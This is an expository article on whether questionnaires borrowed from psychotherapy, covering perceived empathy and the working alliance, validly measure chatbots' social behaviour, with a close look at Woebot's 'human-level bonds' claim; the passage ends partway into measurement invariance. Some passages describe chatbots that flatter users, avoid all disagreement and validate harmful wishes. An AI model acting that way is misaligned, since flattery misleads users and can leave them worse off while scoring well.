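# Validity of user perception scales for judging AI social and emotional behavior

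## What the scales ask and how validity is judged

A user perception scale is a questionnaire on which people who have used an AI system rate how it seemed to them, such as how well it understood them, whether it cared, and whether it was working toward the same goal as they were. Researchers and companies use these scales to judge the social and emotional behavior of chatbots, companion apps and robots. Many of the scales derive from psychotherapy research, in which clients have rated their therapists since the late 1950s. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a given interpretation of the scores, and some scales have much more evidence behind them than others.

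In a typical study, people talk to a support chatbot for a few days about loneliness or low mood, then rate statements such as "The chatbot understood my needs" on a numerical scale. The researchers average the ratings and publish the mean as a finding about the chatbot. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a study of the mental-health chatbot Clare, used this approach and reported that users develop a "strong bond" with the system within three to five days, at a level comparable to outpatient therapy with a human. That may be true, but concluding from average ratings that users have formed a bond requires several inferences, and each of them could be wrong.

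### Two families of questionnaire

Perceived empathy is how far a person feels that a system, or a single reply from it, understood and cared about their situation. The scales for it go back to Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centered therapy, who argued in 1957 that a few conditions, including the therapist's empathy, are necessary and sufficient for a client to change. Godfrey Barrett-Lennard wanted to test this on real clients but had no instrument for it. He reasoned that the relationship as the client experienced it would matter most for the outcome, so he wrote statements for clients to judge (Freire and Grafanaki, 2010, *Measuring the relationship conditions in person-centred and experiential psychotherapies*). One item in his Relationship Inventory is that the therapist "realises what I mean even when I have difficulty in saying it".

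In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) later divided empathy into three phases. First, the listener takes in and resonates with what the other person is going through. Second, the listener expresses that understanding. Third, the other person registers being understood, which Barrett-Lennard called received empathy. One phase may not lead to the next, since a therapist may understand but keep quiet, and a client may miss or misread what the therapist says.

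A perception scale measures only received empathy. This is convenient for chatbots, because researchers don't have to settle whether a program resonates with anything. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) treats an inner mechanism for resonating as irrelevant and counts what the user perceives. Researchers who apply Barrett-Lennard's measurement approach to software drop part of his theory, which holds that a listener who mirrors back someone's words with a show of concern, but has no inner response, has not expressed empathy.

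Some scales also reuse Barrett-Lennard's wording. The entry for *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* in the HRI Scale Database, a catalog of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, lists "the robot cares about my feelings" and a complaint about "fixed and automatic" responses. The complaint is nearly word for word one of Barrett-Lennard's, with the robot in place of the therapist. The database's reviewers credit the scale with 5 of 13 points of good practice and found no reported test of its reliability or validity.

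The other family of questionnaires measures the working alliance, the collaboration between client and therapist. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, adapted the idea from psychoanalysis to fit any therapy, defining it as agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and a bond. He expected the strength of the alliance to explain more of a therapy's success than the choice of method. He also thought the concept would apply to students and teachers, community groups and their leaders, and even children and parents, but all of his examples are relationships between people.

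The Working Alliance Inventory turned Bordin's three parts into 36 items, twelve for each. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* describes two twelve-item versions that other researchers produced later. The second, the WAI-SR, was meant to separate the three parts more clearly. Adapting an alliance item to a chatbot mostly means changing a noun. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, a trial of a chatbot for relationship problems, participants rated the statement "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals" from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

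### From answers to a score

Each statement on a scale is an item, and the numbers respondents can choose from are its response options. Items that belong together form a subscale, which is usually scored as the mean of its items. For example, *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* used a twelve-item alliance questionnaire rated from 0 to 5, averaging the eight goal and task items into a collaboration score and the other four into a bond score.

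Half of Barrett-Lennard's items are worded negatively, so someone who agrees with every item does not score as deeply understood. The researcher has to reverse the answers to those items before adding up the total. His clients chose among six options from −3 ("I strongly feel that it is not true") to +3. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot experiment, participants answered the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale on sliders from 0 to 100, and the total was a weighted sum of two subscales. Many studies use only a single item, including eleven of those in the meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026).

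Averaging a user's ratings across items loses information. A user who gives half of the items a 5 and the other half a 1 has the same mean as one who answers 3 throughout, even though the first may have found the bot useful but cold and the second may have had no opinion.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Reliability is the degree to which a score is free of random error. The figure that papers report most often is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the items of a scale move together across respondents. For *k* standardized items with an average correlation of *r* between them,

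α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.89. Adding eight similar items raises alpha to 0.94 but provides no new evidence about what the items measure.

*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) shows how little alpha can guarantee. The study took an eight-item scale about whether people can change their intelligence, replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai", and gave it to 610 people. Alpha was 0.92, which most researchers would be happy to report. Of the respondents, 81% said they had given the word some meaning, such as intelligence or personality, and they had evidently answered accordingly. Among those who had given it no meaning, alpha dropped to 0.55.

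This result is reassuring because the consistency came from people making sense of the items. The second experiment is less reassuring. In it, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives ("cethonit", "wirington") described them, and alpha was still 0.89, against 0.91 for real adjectives about extraversion. Closer analysis suggested that some respondents stayed near the middle of the scale, some rejected everything, and some answered more or less at random. Arias and colleagues blame researchers who take a good result as proof of a meaning that nobody has tested, rather than the statistics themselves. Although "The chatbot cares about me" is not a nonsense sentence, a user who is unsure what caring would mean for a chatbot can settle on a private meaning and stick to it, as the gavagai respondents did.

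In the 1960s, Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff devised a scale of "accurate empathy" for trained raters listening to tapes of psychotherapy. Its median reliability across studies was 0.95. Yet Freire and Grafanaki cite correlations of 0.67 between these ratings and a judgment of how understanding the therapist was, and 0.71 between the ratings and a simple judgment of good against bad. When Truax cut everything the client said from the tapes, the empathy ratings did not differ significantly from those for the full tapes. Raters could hardly judge how accurately a therapist understood a client without hearing the client. Critics concluded that the raters were responding to something more general about the therapist, perhaps voice or style.

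A high alpha for the total score can also hide an unreliable subscale. *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, a survey that used a six-item alliance scale for apps, reported an alpha of 0.85 for the total, 0.68 for the bond items and 0.40 for the task items. Part of the drop occurs because the subscales are shorter. By the formula above, two items that correlate as well as the average pair in this scale would have an alpha of only about 0.65, so the bond subscale is about as reliable as its length allows. The task subscale falls well below that level and gives little support for claims about agreement on tasks.

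### What counts as evidence of validity

The usual definition of validity comes from the 2014 *Standards* of three American professional bodies in education and psychology. As Sireci and Benítez (2023) explain in *Evidence for Test Validation*, validity under this definition applies to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, so a questionnaire cannot be certified as valid in general. For example, an alliance scale might work well for identifying users who are about to quit but poorly for ranking two bots.

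Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, where they define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation. A perceived-empathy scale raises the same problem because it might measure general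 liking for the bot instead.

Evidence about item content comes from comparing the items with a definition of the construct. Barrett-Lennard had five judges review his items and removed those that did not express the intended quality.

Researchers usually interview respondents to find out how they interpret the items. Sireci and Benítez describe a survey question on the importance of family. Dutch respondents thought of their household, because the Dutch word *gezin* means the nuclear family, while Spanish respondents included wider relatives, so researchers could not compare their answers. The word "empathy" is at least as open to interpretation. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found five components in what participants said empathy meant to them: understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Two users could therefore give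 a bot the same high mark for empathy, one for its kindness and the other for its practical advice.

Internal structure is the pattern of correlations among a scale's items. If a scale has four subscales, its items should fall into four clusters, which are normally identified by factor analysis. A 1986 analysis of Barrett-Lennard's inventory found four clusters matching his subscales, but half of the items did not clearly belong to any one cluster.

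A scale's scores should correlate with other measures in the pattern that the theory predicts. Sireci and Benítez give the example of 178 adults who took two tests of reading and mathematics. The two sets of reading scores correlated at 0.73, while reading and mathematics scores correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. The higher correlation is evidence that the two reading tests measure the same thing, and the lower ones are evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that reading scores reflect something distinct from mathematics.

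The last kind of evidence is a score's relation to a criterion, an outcome or behavior that is measured separately and that a valid score should relate to. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who uses a block-arranging test only because it may predict something else he cares about. Prediction requires that the criterion come later than the score. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, reports a correlation of 0.26 between alliance scores and how often people used their chatbot, but both measures came from the same questionnaire. Feeling allied with a bot may lead people to use it more, or frequent use may produce the feeling. The *Standards* count relations to criteria among relations to other variables, and add the consequences of using the scores as another kind of evidence.

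### Who does the rating

An expert's ratings may be no more valid than the user ratings they are used to check. Cronbach and Meehl warned of this problem in tests that use psychiatrists' ratings as the criterion. For empathy, the choice of rater matters a good deal because different raters have different information.

The user knows what they meant and how the reply felt. Suh and colleagues had 109 information workers rate each of a language model's replies in 695 conversations. A single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation, and the workers explained their ratings by citing expectations that a reader of the conversation could not have seen. A bystander, often a crowdworker, has only the transcript and frequently has to guess how the user felt. A trained expert has the same transcript plus practice and a coding guide. A language model can apply that guide to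 thousands of transcripts.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of outside rater (experts, crowdworkers and language models) on 200 conversations and 21 rating questions. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Crowdworkers were less reliable. Experts agreed well on visible acts, such as whether a reply explored the other person's experience (0.76), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of that experience (0.29). The second question is close to what most perceived-empathy scales are meant to measure.

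Outside raters can agree with one another and still disagree with the user. When Suh and colleagues had a language model estimate the users' own ratings on five levels, the rank correlation was 0.37. The figures of 0.60 and 0.37 can't be compared directly because they come from different statistics, tasks and conversations, but the gap is consistent with a long record of findings in psychotherapy. Barrett-Lennard reports that judges' ratings of empathy usually correlated only weakly with clients' ratings, and that therapists' ratings of themselves correlated only slightly better. He thought weak correlations were to be expected because much can be lost between one phase of empathy and the next, and he would have distrusted a study that found a strong one.

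That explanation is perhaps too convenient, since it could account for any low correlation, and some of the disagreement looks like ordinary noise. In a 1982 study that Freire and Grafanaki describe, 28 clients watched a video of their own session and rated how understood they had felt at particular moments. Observers' ratings of single responses correlated only 0.10 to 0.27 with the clients' ratings. When the researchers pooled the clients' ratings over whole episodes or sessions, the correlation rose to 0.42. Even at that level, an observer's score is a poor substitute for asking the client.

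## Deciding what a score is meant to show

An observer's score is a poor substitute for the client's only if the researcher wants to know how the client felt. A trained observer may be the better judge of whether the therapist explored what the client was saying. The researcher therefore needs to write down the claim the score has to support before choosing a scale.

Suppose a company gives users of its support chatbot a perceived-empathy scale and gets a mean score of 5.8 out of 7. The company could take this to mean that users felt understood, that the chatbot behaves in an empathic way, that talking to it benefits people, or that the chatbot has empathy. Each of these interpretations of the same score needs different evidence to support it.

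### Four claims from one score

A self-report most directly supports the claim that users felt understood. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on measuring outcomes in trials of medical products, distinguishes reports by patients, observers and clinicians from performance tests. It recommends that companies explain why the type they chose suits what they want to measure. A company that uses self-report to measure feeling understood can explain that only the user knows the feeling. It still has to show that users read the items as it intended and weren't just rating how much they liked the bot.

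The claim that the chatbot behaved empathically is about its replies. Supporting it requires transcripts, a definition of the behavior, and raters who agree on when they see it. User ratings are weaker evidence here because they also depend on what users believe about the system. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers led participants to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Participants in the caring group rated the AI as more empathic. They also talked to it differently, so its replies may have changed somewhat too.

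Much of the research on AI empathy doesn't measure users' own experience. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. According to the *Teaching* column in APS Observer, the review covered 23 studies, and the most common design had independent readers rate replies to written scenarios. Those ratings are evidence of how the replies come across to a bystander, but they can't establish that a user felt understood, because no user takes part in that design.

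To claim that the interaction benefits people, the company would need to measure an outcome such as loneliness or symptoms later, and compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot. A high score for feeling understood would not be enough, because someone can feel understood by a system that encourages them to quit their medication.

Whether a chatbot has empathy depends first on what "empathy" means. In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an overview from the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody defines it differently. He and his coauthors prefer to name its parts: perspective taking (building a model of another person's thoughts and feelings), vicarious affect (feeling something similar oneself) and compassion (concern for the other person and a wish to relieve their suffering). Researchers could test the first by comparing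 a chatbot's guesses about users' feelings with what the users report. A user's rating is hardly evidence of the other two, because the user sees only the text. A developer may not need those two anyway. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, start from the premise that different applications need different combinations of the capabilities associated with empathy.

### Writing the inferences down

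The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a method for checking whether a score supports a claim. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he recommends listing every inference between the answers and the conclusion, stating what each one assumes, and judging whether those assumptions are plausible. His scheme has four inferences, called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication.

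Say the company randomly assigned users to an old version of its chatbot, which scored 5.3, or a new one, which scored 5.8. It wants to release the new version on the grounds that it will help lonely people more.

| Inference | What the company assumes | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a mean | Users read the items as the company intended, and the scoring rules suit the items | Interviews in which users explain their answers |
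| Generalization: from this mean to the one that other conversations would produce | One evening's chat is typical of the chatbot | Ratings from the same users on several days and topics |
| Extrapolation: from the score to how users felt in the conversation | Users of the new version felt better understood, and did not merely enjoy its tone more | A separate measure of liking, and signs in the transcripts that users felt misunderstood |
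| Implication: from the feeling to the release | Feeling better understood makes people less lonely, with no harm that outweighs it | A trial that measures loneliness some weeks later |

The company probably has decent evidence for the first inference and some for the second, but its argument for the release depends on the fourth, for which the scale provides no evidence. Kane's rule is that more ambitious claims need more support, though he adds that they tend to be more useful, which is why companies want to make them. Evidence that users felt understood does not justify the release. Conversely, if the new version kept users at home and away from their friends, the company would have good reason to withhold it, but the finding that they felt understood would still be valid.

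In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) set out the method as a series of steps for health questionnaires. The researcher defines the concept, the context of use and the meaning of a score, lists the key assumptions, gathers evidence for and against each, then investigates those that remain doubtful. They stress that the studies themselves stay the same. However, when a scale moves from therapists to chatbots, its assumptions need to be checked again.

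A weakness of the method is that the person making the claim also writes the list of assumptions. A company that never thinks of flattery as a rival explanation won't list it, and its argument will look complete. *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in the health professions, mentions a related criticism, that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical. It is best for someone who doubts the claim to review the list before data collection starts.

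### Whether the attribute has to exist

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects much of this framework. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument and draws from it the unorthodox conclusions that validity is a property of the test itself and does not come in degrees. Borsboom also doesn't see how the question of validity can arise if nothing in reality corresponds to the attribute.

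Borsboom also objects to treating correlation as measurement. Scores on any test correlate with many things, so if correlation were enough, "everything measures everything else to a certain extent" and every test would be valid. A perceived-empathy score might help a business predict who will renew a subscription and still measure something other than feeling understood.

The causal account suits the claim that users felt understood, because that feeling exists and can plausibly cause someone to choose a 6 over a 4. The claim that the chatbot has empathy is much harder to support under this account, since people dispute whether the chatbot has any empathy at all, and no pattern of user ratings can settle that.

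Alliance items fall in between. An item stating that the chatbot and the user agree on what is important for the user to work on seems to presuppose that the chatbot has a view. If it has none, there is no agreement, so on the causal account the item cannot measure it. Kane's method allows a narrower interpretation, that users judged that they and the chatbot agreed. Borsboom and colleagues could also accept this interpretation, since the judgment exists, but "alliance" describes two parties and the judgment is a fact about only one of them.

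Causes of this sort are hard to establish, but a developer can often manipulate the supposed cause. For conversations about everyday annoyances, the company could build a version of the chatbot that is just as warm but regularly gets the user's point slightly wrong. If the perceived-empathy score barely changes, it depends on warmth and has little to do with being understood. Kane's method is more practical for planning a study, and the causal account helps researchers examine any attribute the plan names by asking what would have to change for the score to change.

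### Whether the user's feeling is enough

Psychotherapy researchers have used clients' ratings of empathy as a standard measure since Barrett-Lennard. If he was right to put the client's experience first, then for many purposes the construct to measure is the client's perception itself, rather than something more real behind it.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) take this approach to AI in *In praise of empathic AI*. They ask whether people who receive an AI system's expressions of empathy feel listened to, understood and cared for, and set aside whether the system can have empathy. They note that a skilled expression of empathy can leave its recipient unmoved, which a third party's ratings would miss. They also compare chatbots to fictional television characters, who engage viewers who know the characters aren't real. In one study they cite, people who disclosed personal matters to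 a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who disclosed them to another person.

One can go further and hold that feeling heard is good in itself, as relief from pain is. On this view, a user can benefit from feeling heard even if the AI does not care about them.

Inzlicht and colleagues are more cautious about long-term effects. Unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behavior, for instance by validating someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. Users who get used to a listener that never tires might also become dissatisfied with their friends. Both harms could occur alongside a high perceived-empathy score, and the validation might even raise it. The best case for perception scales therefore supports using them to show that users felt understood, but leaves open whether the interaction did them good.

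Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks that this leaves out most of what people want from empathy. In a talk covered in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she said that AI can appraise and discuss emotions, which may help people who want to regulate their feelings. Her objection, which she first made in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023), is that a friend who listens for an hour gives up that hour, while AI "entails no emotional or time cost", so its attention can't show the recipient that they matter more than anyone else. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she adds that human empathy changes what the recipient expects from the relationship, including how close it will be and whether the other person will stay committed. In experiments she presented in May 2026 under the title *The Predictive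 Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, people's perception of human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

If people value empathy less when it takes little effort, they will rate an AI's empathy lower once they know its source, and a perception scale will register the drop. Scores are harder to interpret when users know they are talking to an AI and still rate it highly. Some of them may have found the words comforting and expect nothing more. Others may have concluded, as they would about a friend, that the AI is now on their side and will go to some trouble for them later. Both groups can have the same score, but the second is mistaken about an important matter, what the AI will do for them. To tell the groups apart, a researcher would have to ask users what they expect of the system.

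Tagesson and Stenseke reply to Perry that the value of empathy can't depend solely on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child is valuable whether or not the child believes it is genuine. They also expect attitudes to soften as systems become more personal, with algorithms that are tuned to one user and prioritize that user over everyone else. The parent example is persuasive, but by the same reasoning, a user's confidence that a chatbot's empathy is real cannot make it real.

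Inzlicht and Perry have since written *AI-Generated Empathy* with Ong and a fourth author. It concludes that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but give lower ratings when they believe an AI wrote it. People also tend to prefer human empathy even when they have rated the AI higher or would have to wait for a human. This suggests that the ratings don't capture everything people want from empathy. A company that wants to claim that users would choose its chatbot over a person should therefore offer them that choice and record how many choose the chatbot.

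### An alliance with something that always agrees

The objection is more specific for the working alliance, where agreement on goals means little if one party would have agreed to anything. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) build a proposal on this point in their viewpoint article *From Alliance to Nexus*. In human therapy, they write, the alliance goes through ruptures, periods in which client and therapist disagree on goals, stop collaborating on tasks or feel tension in the bond. Ruptures often follow a challenge from the therapist, and clients can benefit greatly when both acknowledge and repair them. Chatbots that flatter users and avoid confrontation don't give them this opportunity.

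Cadena and colleagues criticize the "digital therapeutic alliance", the idea that Bordin's concept of alliance carries over to software. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies and proposed a framework that combines Bordin's goals, tasks and bond with user engagement and various barriers and facilitators. Cadena and colleagues object that these additions don't change the basic idea of an alliance. The framework also makes validation harder, because if engagement is part of the alliance, a researcher can't use it as separate evidence that the alliance score is valid.

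In place of an alliance, Cadena and colleagues propose a "digital therapeutic nexus", choosing the word because it can describe a connection between things of different natures. It has three levels:

- At the **informational** level, the system works like a search engine. A user asks about the early signs of a nervous breakdown and gets a list of symptoms. The system asks no follow-up questions, and the user discloses nothing personal.
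- At the **supportive** level, a user writes that they can't sleep since their divorce and fear that everyone is sick of them. The system validates the feeling, asks questions and suggests general remedies, but avoids confrontation. The user engages readily and never pushes back.
- At the **transformational** level, the system would explore this particular divorce and the user's history of relationships, and work out a plan with them. It would challenge the user where clinically appropriate, watch for misunderstandings and repair them. The user shows some discomfort, perhaps in shorter replies or resistance, which the two then resolve.

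A checklist of such signs, for both the system and the user, is used to classify the dominant pattern over several conversations, so a supportive system that occasionally gives a list of instructions is still classified as supportive. Cadena and colleagues would allow alliance scales only at the transformational level. They think no current system has reached that level, partly because it also requires the ability to work without a clinician's supervision. Below it, they would redescribe the alliance's bond as "perceived alignment", its agreement on goals as "goal mirroring", and its agreement on tasks as "compliance-driven adaptation".

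Two users who each told a chatbot they wanted to cut off a sister might both give top marks to an item about shared goals. The chatbot praised the first user's idea. It asked the second user what she would miss, and after some argument they settled on a difficult phone call. An alliance scale can't distinguish these cases, although only the second involves agreement in a sense that a therapist would recognize.

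The levels are less well supported. Cadena and colleagues report no data on whether two people using the checklist would classify the same conversations alike, or on whether the levels relate to any outcome, and they invite others to validate it. Their premise that genuine agreement is impossible without prior challenge is also too strong. A client and a human therapist may settle on a goal in ten minutes because it is obvious. A supervised trainee therapist would fail the autonomy requirement, yet it would be odd to say that her clients can't form an alliance with her. And a chatbot willing to object might never need to, and the lack of friction would then keep it at the supportive level. The capacity to disagree seems a better criterion than a record of disagreement, and a developer can test for it by giving the chatbot bad plans and seeing whether it objects.

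Researchers who follow the recommendation strictly will also be unable to test it. It implies that alliance scores should predict improvement when a system challenges its users, and predict it less well or not at all when the system only supports them. Testing this requires alliance scores from both kinds of system. Until someone collects them, a reasonable compromise is to use the scale, describe its results as users' perceptions, and report how often the chatbot disagreed with users.

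### Rewriting a claim

People have claimed that users of Clare and Woebot, two mental-health chatbots, bond with them much as clients do with a therapist. Suppose the company now wants to make a similar claim about its chatbot. Of 400 adults who signed up, 150 were still using it on the fifth day and filled in the WAI-SR, the short alliance questionnaire, with "chatbot" in place of the therapist. Their mean on the four bond items was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone finds a published mean of 3.9 for psychotherapy outpatients and drafts the sentence "Users bonded with the bot as with a therapist."

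"Users" is wrong because 250 of them are missing, and people who disliked the chatbot were probably among the first to leave. "Bonded" describes something between two parties that lasts, while the items recorded one party's impression on one day. "As with a therapist" has the least support. It assumes that a 3.8 about a chatbot means the same as a 3.8 about a person, and that five days with an app can stand beside however many weeks the outpatients had spent in therapy. A claim that the data could support is longer:

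> Of 400 adults who started using the chatbot, 150 were still using it on day five and answered our questionnaire. Their average rating was 3.8 out of 5 on four items about feeling liked, respected and cared about by the chatbot. We did not study therapy clients, and we have not tested whether people use these items in the same way for chatbots and therapists. In 4 of 100 randomly sampled conversations, the chatbot questioned something the user had said.

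Someone has to read the transcripts to write the last sentence, but it lets a reader judge how much weight to give the agreement. If the company had also randomly assigned people to an older version and kept track of everyone who left, it could add that the new version made users feel more liked and respected than the old one. That comparison doesn't require a therapist, and it is the more useful of the two for deciding which version to release.

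## Checking an alliance questionnaire borrowed from human therapy

The company behind Woebot, an app that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) in scripted chats of five to ten minutes, published a study claiming that users bond with the chatbot as they would with a therapist. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy and colleagues (2021) changed "therapist" to "Woebot" in the WAI-SR's statements and gave the questionnaire to people who had started using the app within the previous five days. The scores are dated, since most current chatbots generate their replies instead of following a script. However, researchers still adapt the questionnaire in the same way, and the paper reports the mean for every item, so readers can check which items raised the bond score.

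During the two recruitment periods, 177,212 eligible adults registered. The study covers the 36,070 (20%) who completed both the WAI-SR and a two-question depression screener. The other 80% presumably include many who had already stopped using the app. Four of the five authors worked for Woebot Health and held stock options, and the fifth had received fees from it. The company does not share the data, so outsiders have only the published averages.

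### Twelve statements about Woebot

The statements below are shortened. The last column lists what Woebot would need for each one to be true.

| Part | Statement | Mean (1–5) | What Woebot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Woebot and I respect each other | 4.20 | Regard for the user |
| Bond | Woebot likes me | 3.89 | Feelings about the user |
| Bond | Woebot appreciates me | 3.73 | An opinion of the user |
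| Bond | Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | 3.54 | Concern, and standards to disapprove by |
| Goal | We are working towards goals we agreed on | 3.54 | The ability to agree to a goal |
| Goal | We agree on what I should work on | 3.45 | A view of what matters |
| Goal | We understand which changes would be good for me | 3.12 | Some understanding of the user |
| Goal | We collaborate on setting goals | 2.88 | A part in setting them |
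| Task | What I do with Woebot will help me change | 3.28 | Suitable exercises |
| Task | The way we work on my problem is correct | 3.23 | A suitable method |
| Task | Woebot gives me new ways of looking at my problem | 2.93 | Useful material |
| Task | I am clearer about how I might change | 2.53 | Useful material |

The four bond items average 3.84, the four goal items 3.25 and the four task items 2.99, for an overall mean of 3.36. The title's claim of "human-level bonds" is based only on the bond score. Without the bond items, the mean drops to 3.12, just above the middle of the scale.

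All four bond items assume the program has a mind, because a program without one can't like or respect anybody. The task items require only that the program be useful, and they received the lowest ratings. Users rated mutual respect with Woebot 4.20 and being clearer about how they might change 2.53. However, they had used Woebot for only five days, and few people would be much clearer about how they might change after five days with a human therapist.

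It is hard to know what users meant when they gave Woebot a 5 for mutual respect, since its scripts reminded them that it was not a person. Some may have meant that it was polite or that its writers seemed to respect their users. Others may have been playing along, and some may have believed that Woebot respected them. Interviews about the items could have distinguished these interpretations, but the study has only the ratings.

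A user might also think that a question about a script's feelings has no answer. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians playing patients filled in the WAI-SR after a text-based intake interview with an AI, and they could mark items as not applicable. In 50 of 120 encounters, they marked every item that way. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since the WAI-SR came first and the clinicians completed the later questionnaires at high rates. They objected to questions about long-term therapy goals after a single diagnostic interview, which is different from objecting that an AI has no feelings. Requiring an answer from 1 to 5 would hide either objection. Researchers who adapt the scale should offer a "not applicable" option and report how often people chose it for each item.

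Some researchers drop the items that fit badly, but they don't always choose the same ones. In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of the Polish-language chatbot Fido, the researchers considered the goal and task items less relevant because users set their own goals and tasks as they went, so they also reported the bond average separately. This is a sensible reason to distrust the eight goal and task items, but the four bond items rest on the most assumptions about the bot.

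Researchers usually defend the WAI-SR by pointing to its record in psychotherapy. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites an alpha above 0.80, correlations above 0.64 with another alliance questionnaire, and factor analyses that support the three expected parts. This evidence comes from people rating other people, and there is less of it than such citations suggest. The editorial *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* summarizes a review of 66 studies of the Working Alliance Inventory, published between 1989 and 2021. Most of the studies lacked evidence for the inventory's measurement properties, including whether its items cover the right content and form the expected clusters, and the evidence on discriminant validity was conflicting.

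### The cutoff for a "high" alliance

Darcy and colleagues counted a bond score of 3.45 or more as high, and the average score in every age and gender group in their sample exceeded it. They took this threshold from *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* (Jasper, Weise and colleagues, 2014), which analyzed the alliance in 64 patients treated for chronic tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Of these patients, 26 attended group CBT in person, and 38 used an internet program and could exchange messages with a therapist once a week.

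Jasper and colleagues state that no suitable norms existed for the WAI-SR, so they made their own labels from the response options, which ran from "seldom" (1) through "sometimes", "fairly often" and "very often" to "always" (5). They called scores up to 2.44 low, scores from 2.45 to 3.44 medium, and scores above that high. The cutoff for a high score falls about halfway between "fairly often" and "very often". They did not derive it from how many patients improved or from what competent therapists usually score.

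A score above 3.45 therefore shows at most that the average answer was nearer to "very often" than to "fairly often", and only if respondents saw those labels. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, people rated a chatbot called Roby from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". On that scale, 3.45 is slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint, which few people would call high.

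A mean above the cutoff also doesn't show that nearly all users scored above it, or that most scored well above it. If Woebot's bond scores followed a bell curve with the published mean of 3.84 and standard deviation of 1.0, about 35% of respondents would fall below the cutoff of 3.45. The abstract gives 3.45 as the bond score of users with and without depression, but the results section gives it only as the cutoff.

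A later study of Clare, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, replaced "therapist" with "Clare" and again treated 3.45 as the start of a high alliance. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a mean of about 3.6 for the chatbot Therabot as moderate, though it would be high by Jasper's labels. It would be better to report the mean, the spread and the response options without calling the alliance moderate or high.

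The tinnitus trial also supplied one of the human scores that Darcy and colleagues compared with Woebot's, a mean bond score of 3.8 for group CBT. That score came from week 2, and it rose to 4.03 in week 5 and 4.30 in week 9. Week 2 is the fairest comparison for an app that people have used for five days. Woebot tied with the group's week 2 score for bond but scored lower for goals (3.25 against 3.77) and tasks (2.99 against 3.27).

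The patients in the internet program gave their therapists a bond score of just 1.92 in week 2 and 1.95 in week 5. Woebot, a scripted chatbot, scored much higher after five days than these trained psychologists did after five weeks of messages. The two samples differ in many ways, including age, since the tinnitus patients were Germans in their early fifties on average and most Woebot users were younger. But a few of the internet patients also said they had trouble answering because they knew too little about their therapist. Someone who has barely heard from a human may hesitate to say that the human likes them, whereas Woebot's friendly daily remarks gave its users a basis for answering. By week 9 the internet patients' bond score had reached 3.84, the same as Woebot's.

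### Measurement invariance

If people answer the same item by different standards for a human and a bot, equal scores don't mean equal bonds. Measurement invariance is the property that rules this out. Researchers test for it with a model in which a factor, here the felt bond, lies behind the answers to several items:

answer = intercept + loading × felt bond + error

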